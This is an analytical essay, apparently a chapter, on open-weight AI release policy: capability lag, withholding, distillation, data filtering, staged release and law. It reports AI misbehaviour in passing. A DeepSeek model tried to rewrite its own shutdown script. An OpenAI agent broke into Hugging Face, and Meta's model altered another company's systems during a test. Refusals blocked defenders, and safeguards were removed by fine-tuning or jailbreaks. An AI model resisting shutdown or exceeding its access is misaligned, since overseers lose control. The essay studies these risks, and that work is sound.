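In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones at release. The lag is the time from the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general measure of ability, to the day the developer published the open-weight model's weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reached the same level. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek R1 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026.

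Raschka also gives a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro as of December 3. The lag had grown by 29 days since the model's release because nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the best open weights still matched a hosted model that was now 93 days old. Lag measured this way grows every day and drops when a stronger open-weight model appears.

Epoch AI uses the second method for cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compares models on an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists the scores. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160, which put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and two models from April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (162) and Anthropic's Mythos Preview (165). It was therefore about six to seven months behind at the time of the comparison.

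Much of the gap between Raschka's three months for general ability and Epoch AI's six to seven for cybersecurity could reflect a real difference between the skills. Comparing Kimi's 64 days with Epoch AI's figure would exaggerate that difference, because only Kimi's figure is a lag at release. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, only four to five months after the April models appeared. By either method, the lag in cybersecurity is roughly twice as long as in general ability.

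Other tests don't support such a simple rule. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025 but matched Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on cybersecurity. Its lag was therefore shorter on cybersecurity (four months) than overall (six months).

The measured lag of open-weight models can also change with the length of the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short cybersecurity problems, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated computer networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the short problems. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months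 before it. AISI regards the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and it can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

Z.ai's own timed test also suggests that GLM-5.3 falls further behind Mythos 5 on long work. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 completed 105 attacks with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

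| Skill and source | Open-weight model | Hosted model at a similar level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | 2 months |
| General ability, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cybersecurity, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short cybersecurity problems, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Long network attacks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |
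| Cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.5 | 4 to 5 months |

Public benchmarks may understate how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions or very similar ones, sometimes by accident. If makers of open-weight models do this more than their competitors, their models will seem closer to the frontier than they are.

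### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI measured a cybersecurity lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the two it tested in 2026. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. The lag therefore shrank in AISI's results and grew in Epoch AI's, but both changes are small compared with the disagreement between tests.

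Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) arrives at 4.4 months in another way. It uses data from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, judged by how long they take people. Hosted models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, and the length they could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is about 0.8 doublings, so the lag is:

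5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

For open-weight models, Mozilla found a doubling time of only 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That is a long extrapolation from two fitted curves, and Mozilla is a prominent supporter of open-source software, but its figure of 4.4 months agrees well with Epoch AI's average.

### From the lag to the catch-up time

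A four-month lag doesn't guarantee four months of protection to a developer that withholds a model, because the lag is measured only for the level an open-weight model has just reached. Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in April, and no open-weight model had matched that score by late October, more than six months later. Fable 5.2 led Raschka's ranking in December with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and nobody yet knows how long that lead will last.

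But open-weight models don't have to match a withheld model exactly to cause the same kind of harm. Five fewer points on an index may make little difference to someone who needs only one working attack. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview less than five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Both models could build complete attacks on their own.

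Uren's argument was premature in June but nearly correct by September. AISI and CAISI both placed GLM-5.2 level with a hosted model from February, which predates the large jump in cybersecurity ability that AISI observed in April. AISI had warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the jump. GLM-5.3 nearly did, about two months after Uren wrote.

In the earlier 60-month calculation, withholding avoided 6 units of harm because the catch-up time was 6 months. With a catch-up time of 4 months, it avoids 4 units, and takedowns of every equivalent model would avoid more harm than that if they prevented at least 7 percent of use. Given the measured lags, withholding by one developer therefore looks like a short-term measure, but the lags don't show that such takedowns are feasible.

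All these lags also count from the date a hosted model became available or its developer announced it. The developer may already have had the model for months. If a developer keeps a model secret, competitors don't learn what is possible, and catching up may take them longer than these comparisons suggest.

### Theft, leaks and training on a model's outputs

Withholding can also end before a competitor builds an equally capable model, because an intruder may steal the weights. A state that stole them would have good reason not to publish them or admit to having them. The developer might then believe it still controlled the model while a very capable attacker had a copy. For a threshold hazard, that could be worse than a public leak, which would at least warn everyone.

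A developer that gives weights to approved recipients, as Meta did with LLaMA, takes a different risk, which is that one of them will leak the weights. If each recipient has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking them per week, the rate assumed earlier for LLaMA, the chance that at least one of 50 organizations does so within 20 weeks is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63 percent. Vetted companies are probably more careful than that, but even a small risk per recipient adds up when there are many recipients. Anthropic instead gave approved users of Mythos Preview access to a hosted model. A user could misuse an account or have it stolen, but this wouldn't spread the weights, and Anthropic could close the account.

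Hosting a model without releasing its weights still exposes its answers. A competitor can send the model many requests, record the answers and train another model to imitate them. This form of distillation doesn't copy the weights, and the imitation may be weaker, but it can save the competitor much of the work of learning to solve difficult tasks. A provider can look for accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests, but the competitor can spread the requests over many accounts.

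Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment. The suggestion is weak evidence of copying, since models trained on similar material can resemble each other without it.

Z.ai gave Reuters another explanation, saying that it made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2's base model in longer and more varied task environments. If so, Z.ai more than doubled its score on one test of writing attacks in about two months without training a new model from scratch. Stopping distillation would then lengthen the catch-up time less than Graphistry's explanation suggests. Distilling Mythos Preview directly would also have been difficult, because only vetted organizations had access to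 it.

### Delays by developers that intended to publish

Most developers that withhold weights do so for commercial reasons as well as for safety, and it is hard to tell how much each matters. The motive is clearer when a developer promises to publish a model and then delays it. On July 11, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open-weight model, which was due the following week. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that it couldn't take the weights back after releasing them. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model on August 5, a little over three weeks later.

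In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese company had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai said it would use the time to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards, which included training the model to reject malicious tasks, screening risky requests and monitoring the model's work. Z.ai can screen requests and monitor work on its hosted version, but not on a copy on someone else's computer.

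The two-week delay doesn't seem to have made GLM-5.3 much harder to misuse. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the test, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers distrust open weights, but the result is not surprising, because the safeguards in a published model have to withstand users who can alter it. The delay may have helped the security partners who tested GLM-5.3 early more than it helped Z.ai improve the model's refusals.

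Some hosted models also had restricted releases that summer. The US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had chosen to restrict the release of Mythos Preview in April without such a request.

### An estimate of deaths from open release

The most explicit estimate of what withholding could prevent concerns biological weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) estimates that publishing open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make such weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. The baseline is a world where nobody publishes such models and hosted models have good safeguards against this use.

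"In expectation" means the number is an average over outcomes, most of which involve no deaths. Greenblatt puts the toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths. Getting to 100,000 expected deaths would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of a pandemic much worse than COVID-19.

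Greenblatt then values each death at $1 million to $10 million, including wider economic damage, which gives a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To justify this cost on economic grounds alone, open weights would have to raise economic output by around 0.1 to 1 percent compared with offering the same models as hosted services. Greenblatt doubts that they would.

The estimate depends heavily on how many people are willing to attempt such an attack and at least slightly competent. Greenblatt calls it quite uncertain, and it is based on judgment rather than a record of past attacks. One reader objected that terrorists have many cheaper ways to cause great damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential attackers but thought that a small number of slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce probabilities this low. Several years without such a pandemic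 wouldn't show whether the estimate is right, because at an added risk of 0.33 percent a year, there is a 97 percent chance that none occurs in ten years.

A single developer can prevent only part of this harm. If it withholds the first such model and a competitor publishes an equivalent four months later, the delay prevents about 33,000 expected deaths. The figure of 100,000 a year applies to an agreement or law that restrains everyone.

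Despite the estimate, Greenblatt advises people who worry most about losing control of powerful AI not to campaign against such releases. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent and thinks that open weights reduce it a little by helping researchers outside the large companies and making the public more aware of what AI can do. If that reduction is large enough, it outweighs the deaths. He doesn't recommend publishing the models either, because doing so would be expected to kill many people, while the reduction in the later risk of takeover is quite uncertain. He expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can speed up AI research by about half or can copy themselves and survive without human help.

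The benefit to research is the weakest part of this argument. Another reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest DeepSeek models and mostly worked with much smaller ones, with 8 or 32 billion weights. If that is still true, a developer could withhold only the largest models and preserve most of the research. Greenblatt conceded that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use bigger models over time. He also noted that the benefit would shrink if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to hosted models.

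### Who goes without

Supporters of open weights often cite uses that have little to do with hazardous models. Mozilla's examples include speech models for te reo Māori, the language of New Zealand's Māori people, and a model that runs on farmers' phones in East Africa and diagnoses diseased cassava leaves. A general ban on open weights would affect both uses, but a policy of withholding only the few models with dangerous abilities wouldn't affect either.

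Withholding has more direct drawbacks in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need the same skills. Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that secure critical software. Just Security, a law and policy site, counted 11 founding partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and 40 other organizations. Anthropic also offered $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Even so, a small company or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program was much less likely to get access than a large technology company.

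When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few providers shouldn't control them. Z.ai sells a competing product, but the point holds because attackers can choose the least protected target. A program that protects 50 large organizations leaves attackers plenty of other targets.

Refusals can also keep people who already have an account from using a model. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion in July 2026. Leading US models refused to help investigate because a victim's questions about an attack look much like an attacker's. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai had published the month before, without persuading a provider that its purpose was legitimate.

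The incident is good evidence that strict safeguards can harm defenders during an attack, and a provider's control over the agent's model hadn't prevented the break-in. It is weaker evidence against withholding weights. Hugging Face could have used a hosted model if it had obtained vetted access in advance, or if the provider had a quick way to approve victims of an attack. It also managed with a model that AISI and CAISI measured as about four months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. If developers had published weights a few months late, Hugging Face would still have had a model to use, though an older one.

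Refusals also push some use toward models with weaker safeguards. A user whose request Fable 5 refuses can download GLM-5.3, and Anthropic then can't see what that person does or close the account. If most of those users are harmless, they lose little by switching, and the dangerous ones become harder to notice. Nobody seems to have measured how many people switch for this reason, so it isn't clear whether switching cancels much of the benefit of withholding.

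### What defenders can do with the months gained

By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Glasswing's members had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Fixing each one still requires someone to write a patch, test it and get it onto users' machines, and many organizations install updates late.

Repairing a flaw can even help attackers for a while, because open-source developers often publish the corrected code before they send the update to users. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what the flaw was and attack people who haven't received the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to do this with corrections to the Firefox browser. The model produced working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. In one case, visiting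 a website was enough to let the attacker take files from a Firefox user's computer.

Shortening the time between publishing a software fix and delivering it to users would help against GLM-5.3 and every later model. A browser maker could plausibly do this within a few months. The benefit would last longer than that of fixing any one flaw, because developers keep writing software with new flaws.

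Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes in support of open models, doubted that the delay had mattered so much. In early October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month with little visible damage, he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of the existing problem rather than a sudden change. Later that month, a series of serious vulnerabilities emerged in widely used software, including PHP and GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

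October's events can't show what an April release would have done. By October, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for six months, so the limited damage could mean either that the danger was always modest or that the head start worked. The newly disclosed flaws also come from mixed sources, since defenders use AI to search for flaws too. A useful test would compare attacks on software that Glasswing's members had examined with attacks on similar software they hadn't.

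With biological weapons, defenders could do more to reduce the danger permanently. Companies that make DNA to order could check each sequence against known dangerous ones and verify the buyer's identity. Greenblatt thinks that much better screening could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, though not from later models that help experts design new pathogens. Four months is probably too short to introduce these checks at every supplier, so withholding would help most if governments and companies had already started.

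## What experiments can establish before weights are published

A developer that delays publishing a model can use the time to test what other people could do with its weights. The tests need to include the model without its provider's filters, because someone who downloads the weights can leave the filters out. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 percent of tests with the provider's filters active and in 40 percent without them.

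Refusals are also cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who used LoRA fine-tuning to undo the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. To assess the risk of publishing, a developer therefore has to make the version a malicious user would want, keep it private and test it. Broadly, the developer trains the model to stop refusing, trains it further in the dangerous field, gives it tools such as a web browser, and compares the result with other models and with human experts. A more skilled attacker might still produce a more dangerous model from the same weights than the one the developer tested.

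### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI estimated the worst-case risks of gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

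The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

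The main comparison was between the modified gpt-oss and o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

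The extra cybersecurity training made little difference. Like o3, the model failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

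OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how these results led to the release. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could push the model to the High threshold, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified versions did not reach it. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well, so OpenAI considered the marginal risk small.

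The second conclusion is fairly well supported. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the competing open models the same extra training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. The first conclusion is harder to check. METR (2025), which reviewed the method before the release, described o3 as close to the High threshold in biology, so the margin may have been narrow. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations and did not fully adopt one to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore see that the modified model scored about as well as o3 or worse, but not how far either model was from the High threshold.

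The review also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example was a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. Such a company might make the model more dangerous without intending to.

Few other developers have reported such tests. The AI company Thinking Machines described one in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in July 2026. It trained versions of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, and found them comparable to existing open-weight models on chemical, biological and cyber tasks. The paper describes removing refusals but does not mention further training in those fields, so the test was probably less demanding than OpenAI's.

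There is no standard set of attacks for testing a model, so developers can choose ones that make it look safe. Casper and colleagues list this among 16 open technical problems, which range from choosing training data to tracing derivative models. They point out that a safeguard can survive one kind of modification and fail against another, and that changing an attack's settings can change the result. Researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, and less often pruning, quantization and model merging.

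### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a test finds a dangerous ability, the developer can withhold the model or try to build one without that ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach by filtering biology text out of the training data. They trained several models from scratch, one on all the text and the others on filtered versions. All the models had the same design, with 6.9 billion weights, and were trained on 550 billion tokens.

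The filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which was about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. The strict version removed all of them. In another version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents so that harmless ones could stay. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

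O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer got 46 percent right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could guess, and added a separate test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on the separate test. On general knowledge and common sense, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

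The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been left out, making up to 10,000 small adjustments to the weights. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with defenses added after their initial training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid those added defenses, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

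This is a large improvement over earlier defenses, but the attack is still inexpensive. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $130 at the H100 rental price given earlier. An attacker who can run 10,000 steps can usually run more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. But only one attacker has to assemble such a collection, because others can copy it.

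Filtering also fails when a user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic, prevented the models from using the abstracts this way, but no combination of defenses withstood attacks that used both further training and supplied text.

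How much this weakness matters depends on what the model adds to the text. A person who can find a paper can also read it, so a model that only repeats its contents gives little help. A model that finds the right papers, combines them and corrects the user's mistakes would be much more useful. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that nobody had tested whether large models without the relevant knowledge are also worse at searching.

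### Why the evidence on filtering is mixed

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered some hazardous material out of the training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way. gpt-oss was no worse at biology, though they had expected it to be.

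Casper and colleagues count this as evidence against filtering, though they say the details of the method may explain it. The two experiments were quite different. A model trained on half of the biology text can still learn most of the facts, because the same facts appear in many documents. The OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways, whereas O'Brien and colleagues changed only the data. Developers seldom publish how much they filter, which makes closer comparisons difficult.

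How well filtering works also depends on the type of ability. Casper and colleagues find better results for filtering out a whole field of science than for filtering out a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise technical facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up a tendency from almost any text. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that filtering may be better at preventing a model from helping with weapons than at preventing offensive text.

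It is also uncertain whether the results hold for the largest models. GLM-5.3 has more than 100 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, but the largest had only 1.8 billion weights. The makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) explains that other researchers improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by training it on those genomes. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can tell how much the filtering had reduced those abilities.

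Developers may be able to combine filtering with stronger methods. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also repeatedly adjusted the model during its main training to make it worse at predicting such text. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If the same ratio held for a large model, an attacker who would have needed 300 million tokens after filtering alone would need 6 billion, which is much harder to collect for a specialized and dangerous subject.

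The UK AI Security Institute considers the choice of training data one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with audits that give testers full access to the weights. Several of its researchers worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so this isn't an independent endorsement.

### Staged release as an experiment

Laboratory tests measure a model's capabilities but can't show how people will use it. A staged release can show some of this while the developer can still withhold the weights. Thinking Machines proposes giving defenders hosted access first, so that they can find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the provider's servers, and safety researchers could examine its internal workings. Monitored public access would show common kinds of misuse before the weights are published.

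Hosted fine-tuning is particularly informative because the provider can see what users train the model to do and can close their accounts. But people with harmful plans may avoid such a service or disguise their training data.

A hosted stage can also produce direct benefits. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It could do this without publishing the new model's weights. However, the number of vulnerabilities that developers had repaired would be more useful than the number found for deciding when to publish the weights.

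Rare misuse is much harder to detect in a trial. Suppose 1,000 approved people use a hosted model and none misuses it. The true rate of misuse could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, because at that rate there is a 5 percent chance of seeing no cases:

(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05

If 100,000 people then downloaded the weights and behaved like the approved users, as many as 300 might misuse the model. They would probably behave worse, since the developer chose the approved users for their trustworthiness. For a threshold hazard, a trial that finds no misuse is weak evidence of safety, so the decision has to rest mainly on tests of the modified model. For a volume hazard, monitored public access is more useful, because common misuse will show up quickly.

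Some methods might extend the hosted stage. A developer could put part of a model on users' machines and keep the rest on its own servers. Casper and colleagues warn that this slows the model and that users might reconstruct the missing part. Another method runs the model on encrypted data, but so far it is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights.

The main gap is in the rules for moving from one stage of release to the next. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify wider access or what should halt it. Without such rules, a developer can go through the stages and still release the weights on a date it had already chosen, regardless of what it learned along the way.

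### Who decides, and on what threshold

The framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November 2026 is an attempt at such rules. Tse and colleagues ask developers to simulate malicious modification, give auditors full access and compare the model with existing open and hosted ones. The developer then places it in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions without refusals.
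- **Yellow:** the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, with added safeguards.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again.

Tse and colleagues recommend lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a developer can't correct mistakes after publication. But they give no formula. The developer weighs the model's abilities, its likely users and their surroundings against how well society can withstand the harm. So a model could move from yellow to green because defenders had improved, even if the model hadn't changed.

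This leaves a lot of room for interpretation. GLM-5.3 kept its hacking ability after others removed its refusals, which counts against a green rating. But a yellow rating allows a staged release, and Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3's release as an example of one, even though it ended with full publication two weeks after the announcement. The developer also makes the decision, and it may have a commercial interest in publishing.

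*MAIAM*, the tiered scheme from September 2026, would instead have independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers and certify which tier each model belongs in. Models for learning could have open weights. Models for research and development could be open or gated, while those at or near the frontier would not be downloadable. Evaluators would rate each model's capability, autonomy, possible consequences in its field of use, and purpose and safety record. The highest rating would determine the model's tier.

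A model whose safeguards people can remove would get the narrowest access its tier allows or move up a tier. Since determined fine-tuning usually removes current safeguards, a strict evaluator could apply this rule to almost every open-weight model. The scheme would also need governments to give evaluators authority over developers, and other countries to recognize the evaluators' decisions.

DeepSeek adopted its own release policy on December 3, 2026. ChinaTechNews reports that the company now requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. It will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading hosted ones. The policy, which TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes as placing conditions on future releases, leaves the decision to DeepSeek.

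Comparing a model with those already available measures its marginal risk, so this test allows releases that are more dangerous as other models improve. OpenAI guarded against this with gpt-oss by also applying a fixed threshold.

### Publishing a model that lacks the dangerous ability

If filtering worked fully, a developer could publish a generally useful model without later having to get copies taken down, because every copy would start without the dangerous knowledge, whichever hub it came from. The developer would also give up much less than by withholding the whole model, so competitors might be more willing to filter too.

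This seems partly possible for biology. Thinking Machines points out that much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily infer. Legitimate biologists would lose some help, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give trusted users of a hosted model access to a database of the missing material.

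Filtering doesn't remove the need for withholding. The developer still has to keep the dangerous documents private, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the text they had filtered out. If someone assembles similar material and trains a LoRA that restores the knowledge, others can download that small file without repeating the work, and hubs would then have to suppress it. Filtering one model also has no effect on unfiltered models from other developers.

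Cyber skills are harder to separate from useful ones. Developers want models that understand large programs, find mistakes in them and test whether a fix works, and an attacker needs the same abilities. Removing descriptions of attacks from the training data would leave most of these abilities in place.

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2's base model, and Axios reported that this included practice on cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments. Filtering the base model's training documents would therefore not have prevented the improvement at these tasks. Z.ai could have left out the practice, but GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another well-equipped team could have added it.

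OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking and improved it only a little. This offers limited reassurance, because the model's general weaknesses limited its performance, and newer models have fewer of them. A developer that publishes a strong coding model should assume that a well-funded team can train it to attack software, and should time the release according to how quickly defenders can fix their software.

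## What the law can require before and after publication

OpenAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek each decided for themselves when to publish a model's weights. A government can take over that decision, or it can allow publication and later forbid people to host, sell, use or possess a dangerous model. If it waits until after publication, it may have to deal with thousands of owners in dozens of countries instead of one company.

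### Tests and licenses

The United States has no licensing law that requires a developer to get official approval before publishing weights. California's legislature came fairly close in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies they controlled. A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but lets them decide whether to release weights.

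The federal government chose voluntary tests. On August 3, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the Trump administration had settled the details of testing how well the most advanced American models can hack. Open-weight models are exempt, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Yicai's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reported that only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities need to go to the government before release. The administration had still not released the framework's text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and said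 it was unclear which models it covered.

The exemption is hard to reconcile with the argument about irreversible decisions, which supports more caution with open weights. It makes more sense if open-weight models only match hosted models that have already passed the tests. Even then, the government would have tested the hosted model with its safeguards in place, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

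MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a cybersecurity test in which Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, which would put it outside the government's review. MacCarthy also answers the objection that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip its safeguards. He replies that users can also remove safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them. This is only a partial answer, since the provider of a hosted model can notice the fine-tuning and close the account. A better answer is that evaluators can test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

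### Export control and published files

Export controls require a license before someone sends certain technology abroad or, in some cases, shares it with a foreigner at home. Under the US rules, the controls no longer apply once the technology is published, which means that someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. This exemption lets scientists publish their results without asking the government, and it also covers open weights.

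In January 2025, the Commerce Department placed export controls on some model weights for the first time. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that developers needed a license to export closed weights to any country, with some exceptions, if training the model took more than 10^26 computational operations. The law firm notes that closed models had historically been more advanced than open ones. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, calls the control largely symbolic because of its exemptions, above all the one for published weights. A developer would have needed a license to give its weights to a company in India, but not to post the same weights on Hugging Face, where that company could download them.

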